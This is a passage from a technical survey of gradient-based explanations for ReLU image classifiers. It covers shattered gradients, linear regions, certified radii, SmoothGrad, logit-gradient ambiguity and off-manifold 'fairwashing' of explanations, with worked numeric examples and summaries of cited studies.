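Batch normalisation produces a constant part even when all the learned biases are zero, because it subtracts a mean at every layer. For a rough estimate of this effect in an untrained network, suppose that σw² = 2 and that each unit's normalised values follow a standard normal distribution over the dataset. After the ReLU, the values have a mean of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of 1/2. In the next layer, the units' means over the dataset account for 1/π, or about 32%, of the mean square. Batch normalisation subtracts these means and scales the remaining 68% back up to 1, which multiplies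 U by 1/0.68, or about 1.47.

The total stays at 1 while U grows by 47% per layer. If U starts at 1, it reaches about 31 at the tenth layer, so the linear part is typically more than five times the size of the total. The constant part has to cancel most of it, so each part makes up about half of their combined size. In such a network, we can learn little from the linear share about what drives the score, because the score is a small difference between two large numbers.

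Residual connections have a different effect. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal skips the weights and gates. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analysed a simple form in which every layer has such a connection. Without normalisation and with σw² = 2, the variance of the gradient doubles at each layer, because the skipped signal and the weighted signal each contribute an equal amount. Applying the same rule to the two parts gives

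U(l) = 2U(l−1)

V(l) = 2V(l−1) + σb².

With the table's starting values, the linear share levels off at 83% in the residual network but falls towards zero in the plain one. Residual connections therefore protect the linear part from later biases. But the doubling makes very deep residual networks unstable, so practical ones usually also include normalisation, which adds offsets again.

### Whether closed gates explain large constant parts

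In their 2024 review, Wang and colleagues give another reason to expect a large constant part in deep networks. They argue that fewer ReLUs are active in deep layers, so the inactive ones block much of the gradient and the biases contribute substantially to the output. They support this with an earlier observation that networks learn sparse representations, and with the accuracy of the constant part in one CIFAR-100 network, but neither piece of evidence compares networks of different depths.

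The argument does not hold for networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues measured activity in untrained networks and found that units in every layer were on for half of the inputs on average, with or without batch normalisation. They also proved that, in a plain network with standard weights, the variance of the gradient is the same at every depth. Closed gates remove half of the signal at each layer, but the weights are large enough to compensate. Training could make deep layers sparser, but it could also make the remaining weights larger.

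Even if the weights did not compensate for closed gates, those gates would block earlier biases as well as the slope. In the ten-layer network in the middle column of the table, 50% of the units in the last hidden layer are on. If only 10% were on, and those units were otherwise typical, U would fall from 1 to 0.2 and V from 1 to 0.28, so the linear share would drop only from 50% to 42%. If the last five hidden layers were all this sparse, the linear share would drop to 0.3%, as the review's argument would predict. But the output bias would then supply about 80% of V. This bias is the same for every image, so it cannot explain how the constant parts of trained networks classify so well.

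The average activity also does not show whether units in deeper layers stop switching on and off between inputs, which matters more for classification. In the 50th layer of a plain network without batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues found that nearly every unit was either on for all inputs or off for all inputs. Such gates cannot make the constant part differ between inputs. With batch normalisation, most units were on for about half of the inputs, so their gates could carry information about the image.

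Measurements on trained networks are also easier to explain by normalisation than by depth. Li and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the constant part classified far better in VGG-16 than in LeNet5. Depth could explain this, but the two networks also differ in width and design. ResNet-50 has about three times as many layers as VGG-16, yet its constant part was only one percentage point more accurate. Grabska-Barwińska tested VGG-16 and VGG-19 without batch normalisation, and they hardly needed their biases despite their depth.

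A direct test of depth's effect would train otherwise identical networks with different numbers of layers, with and without batch normalisation, and measure both parts of the score in each. Balduzzi and colleagues varied depth but measured gradients, not the two parts. The comparison between LeNet5, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 separates the two parts, but the networks differ in much more than depth.

### Shattered gradients

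Depth has a better-established effect on how much the slope differs between inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues showed this with untrained networks that map one number to another, with 200 units in each hidden layer. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope followed a random walk, because each unit that switched on added its own weight to the slope. Neighbouring inputs therefore had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, with no visible relation between neighbours, which Balduzzi and colleagues call shattered gradients.

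They explain the effect by counting paths. Like the score in the earlier path analysis, the gradient is a sum over active paths, those whose units are all on. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Suppose that half of the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. A path through n layers that is active for one input then has a (1/2)ⁿ chance of being active for the other. The correlation between the gradients is therefore (1/2)ⁿ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

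The same calculation works for inputs that are more alike. If a proportion s of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, the correlation is sⁿ in a plain network. In the simple residual network, it is ((1 + s)/2)ⁿ, because the skipped signal is the same for both inputs.

| Active units in common | Plain, 10 layers | Plain, 50 layers | Residual, 10 layers | Residual, 50 layers |
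|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

A small difference in the gates can thus change most of the slope in a deep network. Residual connections slow the fall in correlation, but it is still exponential. With batch normalisation and a factor β that scales down what each layer adds to the skipped signal, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/(β√n). For a residual network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1 and of 0.1 when β is 1.

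Shattering changes the slope's direction without necessarily changing its size, so it can occur with any average balance between the linear and constant parts. However, it makes the balance at a particular input less stable. Because the jumps in the two parts cancel at every border, the constant part of the 24-layer network with one input must be about as erratic as the slope, except near x = 0, where the linear part is close to zero whatever the slope.

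The exact rates are less certain for trained networks, because the theory describes networks at initialisation and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They also assume that a quarter of the units are on for both inputs, but they found that this proportion rises with depth in plain networks without batch normalisation, so the rate of (1/2)ⁿ is too pessimistic for those networks. Batch normalisation restores the assumed proportion, and therefore the shattering. It keeps the gates informative but makes the slopes of different inputs less alike.

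Balduzzi and colleagues also tried to remove shattering at the start of training. They paired each ReLU with a mirrored copy and gave the two copies opposite weights, so that

W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx.

The whole network then starts as a linear function and becomes nonlinear only as training changes the two sets of weights. On CIFAR-10, such networks trained about as well as residual networks at depths of up to 198 layers. An ordinary ReLU network of that depth did worse than a linear classifier, which was 40% accurate. This suggests that shattering is a large part of why very deep plain networks are hard to train.

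Some evidence suggests that trained classifiers have the problem too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a VGG-16 network applied to consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly from frame to frame than the score itself. This is one video and one network without residual connections, so it shows that the problem can occur after training but not how common it is.

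### How many regions a deep network has

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* links shattered gradients to the number of linear regions. Montúfar and colleagues proved that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. For example, a deep network can produce a sawtooth function with 2ᵏ teeth using 3k + 4 ReLUs, so 34 units are enough for 1,024 teeth. A network with 34 units in a single hidden layer can divide a line into at most 35 pieces.

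Such constructions need precisely chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of the sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length and to the total number of units, however the units are arranged in layers. A unit adds a border where its input crosses zero. For an extra layer to multiply the number of regions, its units' inputs would have to cross zero many times, which requires very steep or very carefully coordinated functions.

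Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but never moved far from its starting value. The initial biases were very small, with a variance of one in a million. In the random model, such biases give a linear share of over 99.99% even after ten layers, if U(1) = 1. A network can therefore have many regions and almost no constant part. Small biases also place most of the borders on these lines close to the origin, which is the black image if black is 0. The initial counts are thus weak evidence about the surroundings of an actual digit.

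In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick extended the theory from lines to spaces with more dimensions. For N units and d input dimensions, they bounded the average number of activation patterns per unit of volume by

(TN)ᵈ/d!

when N is at least d, where T depends on the sizes of the gradients and the distribution of the biases. Depth does not appear in the formula. On planes through the origin and two MNIST images, the number of regions started at about N²/2 and changed little during 20 passes through the training data. For a network with three layers of 20 units, N²/2 is 1,800, compared with more than 10¹⁸ conceivable patterns. The number also stayed near its starting value when they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task for which more regions should help. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes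 that in some of these experiments, shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones.

The bound is less informative for image classifiers than this suggests. If a network's N units are fewer than its input dimensions, the bound is 2 to the power N, the number of conceivable patterns. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for the 60-unit network the theorem limits the number of regions on a plane but not in the whole input space. The theorem also does not cover networks that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks, and it requires the gradients to stay bounded, which training does not guarantee. The experiments may have been too short to show the late drop in regions near the data that Patel and Montúfar describe.

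These results show that gradients in deep networks can shatter without exponentially many regions. The path calculation requires only that some gates differ in each layer. In a plain 50-layer network, if 5% of the active units in each layer change between two inputs, the correlation between the slopes at those inputs is only 0.08, even if the line between the inputs crosses no more than a few borders per unit.

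The size of a region also depends mainly on the number of units. For an input x, the distance to the nearest border is the smallest value, over all units, of

|z(x)|/‖∇z(x)‖,

where z(x) is the number entering the unit's ReLU. In the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), these values are 0.35 and 0.71, so the nearest border is 0.35 away. In their MNIST networks, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, and the results were similar for random points, training images and test images. With 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008, measured across all 784 pixels together. By this rule, doubling the width of every layer brings the nearest border as much closer as doubling the number of layers.

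## How far from the input a gradient explanation holds

Up to the nearest border, the slope predicts every change in the score exactly. Many changes that matter in practice, such as a slightly darker photograph, go further than that, so users of an explanation need to know how wrong the prediction becomes. For a change d of the input, the finite-step error is

f(x + d) − f(x) − w(x)·d,

which is the true score minus the score that the slope predicts. (This is the linearisation error that came up with regularisation, with its sign kept.)

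At x = (1, 0.5), the two-unit network

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 1

has a score of 1 and a slope of (1, 3). Changing both coordinates by the same amount gives these results:

| Change in each coordinate | Length of the step | Predicted score | True score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.42 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
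| −0.5 | 0.71 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first unit switches off when both coordinates have fallen by 0.25. Beyond that point, the error grows from zero as the step gets longer. In the opposite direction neither unit ever switches, so the prediction stays exact for a step of any length. A single radius around the input therefore describes only the worst direction.

### The certified radius

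The distance from x to the nearest border is the smallest |z|/‖∇z‖ over the inputs z of all hidden units. Lee and colleagues prove that the largest ball around x that stays within x's linear region has this radius. For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), the radius is 0.354.

In a deep network, the border of a later unit bends wherever an earlier unit switches. The formula extends each border from x's region as a flat plane, so the more distant planes may be in the wrong place. The nearest plane is correctly placed because no unit switches closer to x.

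Checking one particular step is easier and takes only one extra forward pass. Linear regions are convex, so if x and x + d have the same activation pattern, the whole line between them lies in one region and the error is zero. To cover every step within a limit on the total change over all D pixel values, it is enough to check 2 × D points, each of which raises or lowers one value by the full amount. If the limit applies to each value separately, there are 2 to the power D corners to check. But Croce and colleagues found a formula for this case too, as Lee and colleagues note, which amounts to dividing |z| by the sum of the absolute derivatives. For the two-unit network it gives 0.5/2 = 0.25, the change in each coordinate at which the first unit switched off in the table.

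Computing the radius requires the gradient of every hidden unit, and a separate backward pass for each would be slow. Lee and colleagues freeze the gates, which makes every unit an affine function of the input. They then feed in a vector of zeros and, for each of the D input coordinates, a vector with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the result for the zeros from each of the others gives all the derivatives at once. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, D is about 268,000, and they found that even this method took too much computation without a cluster of graphics processors.

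### Training for wider regions

Lee and colleagues also tried to make the regions larger. The direct approach is to subtract λ times the radius from the training loss, but this has two drawbacks. Only the unit with the nearest border affects the radius, and the ratio |z|/‖∇z‖ can grow without limit as the gradient shrinks. They therefore relax the problem in steps:

1. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes neither the network's output nor the radius. One can therefore require |z| to be at least 1 at every training input, as long as none of them lies on a border.
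2. The ratio is then at least 1/‖∇z‖, so a smaller gradient guarantees a larger distance.
3. A smoother penalty, ‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|), replaces both the ratio and the strict requirement.
4. Averaging the penalty over many or all hidden units gives training more to work with than the nearest border alone.

The penalty resembles the one for support vector machines, which favors a dividing line far from the training points. Here each point may lie on either side of a unit's border, so the penalty doesn't require labels.

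For the first unit at (1, 0.5), |z| is 0.5 and ‖∇z‖² is 2. Doubling its weights and bias makes |z| equal to 1 and the penalty equal to 8, which is 1/0.354², where 0.354 is the distance to the border. At that scale, a lower penalty means a more distant border. However, if C is small, the unit can also lower the penalty by shrinking its weights and bias, which doesn't move the border. With C = 1, dividing the original unit's weights and bias by 8 reduces the penalty from 2.5 to 0.97. The exact radii after training are therefore better evidence of success than the penalty.

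On MNIST, Lee and colleagues computed the radii for 10,000 test digits in fully connected networks:

| Network | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius | Regions containing test digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| Penalty with C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
| Penalty with C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median radius grew about 15 times without a visible loss of accuracy, and about 50 times with a loss of one percentage point, but it is still tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing one pixel by one grey level moves the image by about 0.004. The median radius in the ordinary network is less than a sixth of that, so for a typical digit the certificate covers no other image that an ordinary file could store. In the network with the widest regions, the median radius equals a change of seven or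 eight grey levels in one pixel.

The results were similar for a recurrent network that identifies speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. Its median radius rose from 0.00006 to 0.0002 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.0012 with accuracy at 97%. These accuracies may be slightly too high because Lee and colleagues chose the settings using the test data.

Wider regions are not always more useful for explaining a classifier. In the 98% network with the penalty, digits that shared a region always had the same label, but in the 97% network some similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7, shared one. Such digits have the same slope and intercept for every class, so the network can distinguish them only through the linear part. In a two-dimensional example, the penalty produced a central region where the gradient was zero and a gradient map would be blank. Penalising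 the gradients of hidden units may therefore flatten the scores and enlarge the constant part, though Lee and colleagues did not measure the balance between the constant and linear parts.

### A stable slope and a stable prediction

The certificate covers only the slope, so the prediction can still change within the certified radius. Suppose that a positive score in the two-unit network means one class and a negative score the other. At (1, 0.5) the slope is constant within a distance of 0.354, but the score reaches zero at (0.9, 0.2), which is only 0.316 away, so the explanation remains exact up to the decision boundary and beyond it.

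The opposite happens at (0, 0.75), where both units are off, the score is 1 and the slope is zero. Both borders are only 0.18 away, while the nearest point with a score of zero is 0.88 away. A step of between 0.18 and 0.88 can therefore change the explanation completely without changing the class. Defences against adversarial examples aim to keep the prediction stable, but Lee and colleagues expect that they may also help stabilise the gradient.

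*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) drew attention to explanations that change while the prediction stays the same. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) describes several cases in which researchers altered images so that the saliency maps changed but the classifications stayed correct.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues gives an idea of how common this is. They used an 18-layer ResNet and 1,024 test photographs from Caltech-256, a dataset with 256 classes. For each photograph, they searched for the altered version whose gradient for the correct class differed most from the original gradient, changing each pixel value by at most 8/256 of its range. They could not search by following derivatives because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero or undefined, so they used a genetic algorithm,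 which repeatedly varies and selects candidate images. The predicted class changed for only 42 of the 1,024 photographs the search produced, or about 4%.

Random changes to the input also distorted the gradients. Lee and colleagues measured distortion as the sum of the absolute differences between the gradients before and after the change. The median was 777 for random changes, about 70% of the 1,118 for the worst changes of the same maximum size that their search found. The search may have missed worse cases, and without the size of the original gradients we cannot tell what fraction of each gradient changed. The region-widening penalty reduced both medians by only about 6%, although it cut the largest distortion by 29%. Accuracy hardly changed, and the penalty had far less effect here than on the MNIST radii.

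Lim and colleagues attribute unstable explanations mainly to the networks' jagged decision boundaries rather than to the explanation methods. This is fair for plain gradients, which change only when the function's own slope changes. They instead learn a mask for each image so that noisy copies of the image keep their class when multiplied by the mask. An additional term keeps the sum of the mask's values small. According to their analysis, masks with a smaller sum hold over larger neighbourhoods but are less accurate, because they leave out features that matter only near the original image.

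### Averaging over neighbours

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, is a simpler way to explain a neighbourhood. If the noise ε is Gaussian and there are enough copies, the average approaches the gradient of

f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where E stands for the average over the noise. SmoothGrad thus estimates the slope of a smoothed function f̃, which is a different function from the network.

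Take noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate at (1, 0.5). The first unit is on for 76% of the noisy copies and the second for 92%, so the average slope is

2·0.76·(1, 1) − 0.92·(1, −1) ≈ (0.60, 2.44).

The smoothed function also has a different score, 1.17 instead of 1. The two slopes predict the following changes in the network's score:

| Step | True change | Predicted by the slope | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
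|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.61 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −2 | −1.52 |
| (+0.5, +0.5) | 2 | 2 | 1.52 |

SmoothGrad does better on the long step down, where the first unit switches off, and worse on the other two steps. It averages over directions in which the function behaves differently, so it can be wrong even where the slope is exact.

The advantage of averaging is clearer for a function with fine ripples, such as

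f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x).

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Extrapolating from the exact slope at x = 0 gives a rise of 5.5 for a step of 0.5, but the true rise is about 0.5. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, removes practically all of the ripple when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The remaining slope of 1 better describes the function's robust behaviour. But close to a decision boundary the ripple may determine the class, and then the SmoothGrad explanation omits the reason for the prediction.

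*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* generalises this example using Fourier analysis, which describes a function as a sum of waves. Sharp changes require high-frequency waves. Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, so small, rapid variations dominate the gradient. Averaging over noise works like a low-pass filter, which suppresses high-frequency waves and lets low-frequency ones through.

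The paper measures the complexity of a saliency map by its expected frequency, the average frequency of the pattern across the image. Grainy maps have a high value and smooth maps a low one. It defines the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and of the smoothed function, added up over the training data. For most explanation methods nobody can write down the smoothed function, so the experiments used the change in expected frequency as a stand-in for the gap. These are averages over 1,000 images, in units of 10⁻⁴:

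| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| SoftPlus network, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SoftPlus, (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(βz)), is a ReLU with a rounded corner that gets sharper as β grows. The network in the table used β = 0.9. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), expected frequency rose with β, over ten training runs for each dataset. The graininess of ReLU gradients is therefore largely a property of the functions these networks learn. Depth had little effect on how quickly the high frequencies fell off, in contrast to the shattered gradients of untrained networks.

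The plain gradient of the SoftPlus network is smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and it describes the network that makes the prediction. Rounding the corners during training therefore makes a surrogate unnecessary, but it does not help explain an existing ReLU classifier, because the SoftPlus network is a different classifier. Training stopped at a preset validation accuracy because ReLU networks usually learned faster, so the comparison does not show how rounding affects final accuracy.

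A small gap doesn't show that the map is right, although a large one shows that the method has changed the map's texture. Expected frequency stays the same when a pattern shifts or rotates, so moving all the highlights from a dog to the grass beside it could leave the measured gap at zero. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* presents this invariance as an advantage. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even in the ripple example, where it overestimates the effect of a step of 0.5 by a factor of eleven. The study measures faithfulness to the exact slope, which doesn't guarantee a small error over a finite step.

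### What a slope reveals about the rest of the function

Someone who receives only a score and a gradient map cannot tell whether the slope reflects a small local fluctuation or a broad trend. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* by defining when an explanation is informative. Suppose the recipient knows that the function f belongs to some class of functions. Learning the score at x₀ narrows the class to functions with the same score there. Learning the explanation narrows it further, to those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the remaining set less complex.

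They measure the complexity of a set of functions by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the set can fit random labels. One draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the set with the largest average of label times output. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this maximum. It is zero for a single function, because the coin tosses are independent of the function's outputs.

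For a linear function with an intercept, the gradient and the score at one input determine the intercept, and therefore the whole function. In a ReLU network, they also determine the intercept b(x) of the affine function that applies near x, but not how far from x that function applies.

Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is not informative at all if we allow differentiable functions that stay within a small distance of a linear function but may have steep ripples, like the example above. Suppose g is any such function with the correct score at x₀, and we draw n random inputs. With probability 1, none of them is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can replace g by f near the centre of this ball and join the two smoothly. The new function has f's gradient at x₀ and g's values at all n inputs, so it fits random labels as well as g does. Knowing the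 gradient therefore rules out some functions, but the remaining set can fit random labels as well as before.

The same argument applies to the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, and a similar argument applies to polynomials of any degree. Decision trees are another example, even with a depth of three. Their output is piecewise constant, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and rules out only trees that split exactly at x₀.

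Some assumptions make gradients informative again. Limiting the size of the slope is not enough, but limiting both its size and how quickly it changes is. If the slopes at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points, then

|f(x + d) − f(x) − w(x)·d| ≤ (β/2)·‖d‖².

If β, the limit on how quickly the slope can change, is 2, the finite-step error for a step of length 0.1 is at most 0.01. Penalizing changes in the slope pushes networks toward a smaller β, and limiting the degree and coefficients of polynomials also keeps β small. Another option is to allow a broad class of functions with bounded slopes, and to include in the explanation a radius and a limit on how quickly the slope changes within it. Piecewise linear functions don't need this extra information if the recipient knows where the borders between the linear pieces are.

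No finite β exists for a ReLU network whose slope jumps at a border. But the certified radius of Lee and colleagues is the kind of addition that Günther and colleagues recommend, because the slope is constant within it. Even so, an explanation can satisfy the definition and be of little use. In the ordinary MNIST network, each of the 10,000 test digits lay in a different region, so the slope and intercept at one digit did not apply at any other. The definition requires only that complexity falls, however slightly, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

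The theorems do not establish that gradients are uninformative for trained networks. The proof for rippled functions needs a class in which any function can be altered in a tiny ball around x₀. A network with a fixed number of units may have too few to allow this, and none of the theorems covers a class of such networks. The definition also gives no extra weight to functions that training is likely to produce, so a function with an untypical slope only at x₀ counts as much as one whose slope at x₀ is typical of its surroundings. Günther and colleagues themselves point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature, for which a gradient might be more informative.

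However, the Caltech-256 results suggest that ripples are a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, since random changes of a few grey levels per pixel altered the gradients almost as much as changes found by deliberate search. The slope of a trained classifier, and not only that of an arbitrary function, can be a poor guide to its output on nearby images.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their present form are suitable for this. Their argument is strong when someone receives a gradient without any information about how smooth the model is. They also apply it to developers who debug their own models, but it is weaker there because a developer can run the classifier on changed inputs, compute the finite-step error for the changes that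 matter, and report it with the slope.

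## Whether gradients show what the classifier relies on

Even a slope with no finite-step error describes only one logit, whereas the classifier's decision depends on how the logits compare. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed how much this can matter. Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit. The probability of class i becomes

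exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g),

and the factor exp(g) cancels. Every probability stays the same for every image, but the slope of each logit changes by ∇g, the slope of g. Since g can be any function, a logit's slope can have any structure at all without a change in the classifier's behaviour.

For example, let the two-unit network's output be the logit for class A, and let the logit for class B be 0. At (1, 0.5), adding 5x₁ − 3x₂ to both logits has this effect:

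| | Slope of A | Slope of B | Slope of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| After | (6, 0) | (5, −3) | (1, 3) |

After the change, a saliency map for class A shows no influence for x₂, although the choice between the classes is three times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. The linear part of A's logit rises from 2.5 to 6. The last column stays the same because g cancels in any difference between two logits, so it doesn't affect the linear or constant part of that difference.

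The gradient of a log-probability is safe too, because it is a weighted average of differences:

∇log pᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ·∇(fᵢ − fⱼ).

With two classes, the gradient of the top class's log-probability is the gradient of the gap between the two logits, multiplied by the other class's probability. It nearly vanishes when the network gives the top class a probability close to 1, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate it. Etmann and colleagues used the gap between the top class's logit and its closest rival's. The gradient of this gap does not shrink in the same way, but it explains only the comparison between those two classes.

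*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an alteration to a VGG-19 pretrained on ImageNet. The alteration kept the network's softmax outputs the same, but it made Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits highlight the upper left corner of the photographs. Maps computed from the softmax outputs did not change.

That network was altered on purpose, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large shared slope. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so its gradients with respect to the last layer's weights sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the average of the classes' weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it. But if a network did have a large shared slope, it could not be detected from the network's predictions.

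### Logits as a model of the data

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, so it is puzzling that those of ordinary classifiers often show recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of the images. In this model, exp(fᵢ(x)) is proportional to the probability of finding image x together with label i. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the softmax probabilities, so this reading is consistent with the classifier's output. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of logit i is the gradient of the log-density of images in class i, so it points towards images that are more typical of the class according to this model. Adding g changes the implicit model but not the classification.

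To test the idea, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100. One used score matching, which brings the log-density gradients closer to those of the real data. Another used a penalty with the opposite effect, and a third used an ordinary penalty on the size of the gradient. They then started from random images, followed the gradient to increase the score of a class, and checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised the result as that class.

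| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Slope penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |

The networks trained with a slope penalty or score matching also had the clearest gradient maps. Their maps were better at finding pixels that could be replaced with the image's average colour with little loss of accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret also tested the ordinary network using the gradients of each of the four networks to choose which pixels to replace in its input images. The gradients of the slope-penalised and score-matched networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. A map from another network can only show what the two networks have in common, so this test may mainly measure how well a map finds the object in the image.

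Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that practitioners should avoid explanations based on logit gradients, or at least use them only on networks trained with a slope penalty or score matching. The experiments support a link between the gradients and the data but do not show what causes it. Score matching includes a penalty on the squared slope, and that penalty alone gave more recognisable images and higher accuracy.

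### Directions that the data leave open

Taking differences between logits removes g, but the slope can still be arbitrary in another way. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

0.9·gender + 0.1·income.

The slope exposes the discrimination. Suppose that the bank also records taxes, which are always 40% of income. The quantity 0.4·income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score:

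0.9·gender + 400.1·income − 1000·taxes.

Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but gender now looks negligible beside the other two features.

The two formulas still give the same change in score for any change that can occur in the data. If income rises by 1 and taxes by 0.4, both scores rise by 0.1. The formulas differ only for impossible applicants, such as someone whose income rises while their taxes stay the same. Each slope is correct for its own formula, but the scores of real applicants determine only the part of the slope that lies along the data.

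With images, the slope is unconstrained in far more directions. Anders and colleagues prove that if the data lie on a surface with d dimensions inside a space with D dimensions, then for any smooth classifier there is another that gives the same output everywhere on the surface and has almost any target slope. With derivatives and target values scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the new slope and the target is at most d/D. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if such images varied in only 30 directions, the error would be at most about 0.01. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) had obtained arbitrary explanation maps by making barely visible changes to the image instead of the model. This is a case of the small-step fragility described earlier.

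Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data surface. This makes explanations much harder to manipulate, but it requires an estimate of the surface. Their theorem shows that misleading gradients can exist, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces them.

### Why robust classifiers have recognisable gradients

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, 2023) credit Tsipras and colleagues with first observing that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers agree much better with human perception. Adversarial training acts partly as a slope penalty, and other slope penalties have a similar effect.

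Etmann and colleagues' inequality suggests one reason. If the decision boundary is far from an image, the slope of the gap between the top two logits must point partly along the image, unless the constant part of that gap is large.

Srinivas and colleagues give a more general explanation based on the data surface, or manifold. They add small random noise to an image and compare the output's average squared change under noise perpendicular to the surface with that under noise in all directions. For very small noise, the ratio equals

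‖w_off‖²/‖w‖²,

where w_off is the part of the slope perpendicular to the surface. A classifier is therefore relatively insensitive to noise off the surface exactly when its slope lies mostly along the surface. For the bank's original formula the ratio is about 0.2%, and for the altered one it is over 99.999%.

A slope penalty applies equally to all directions, but reducing the slope along the data makes the labels harder to fit, while reducing it in other directions doesn't affect the fit. Training can therefore remove most of the slope in those other directions. In the bank's case, the smallest weights that leave every decision unchanged are about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. The penalty makes the slope unique, and gender again has by far the largest weight. But the split between income and taxes comes from the penalty rather than the data, because the two features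 always move together.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that a classifier that outputs the true class probabilities has a nonzero gradient only in the parts of the data that carry information about the class. If backgrounds are independent of whether an image shows a cat or a dog, the gradient is zero on the background. But in datasets with many classes, the background often carries information about the class, so even a perfect classifier's gradient could cover the whole image.

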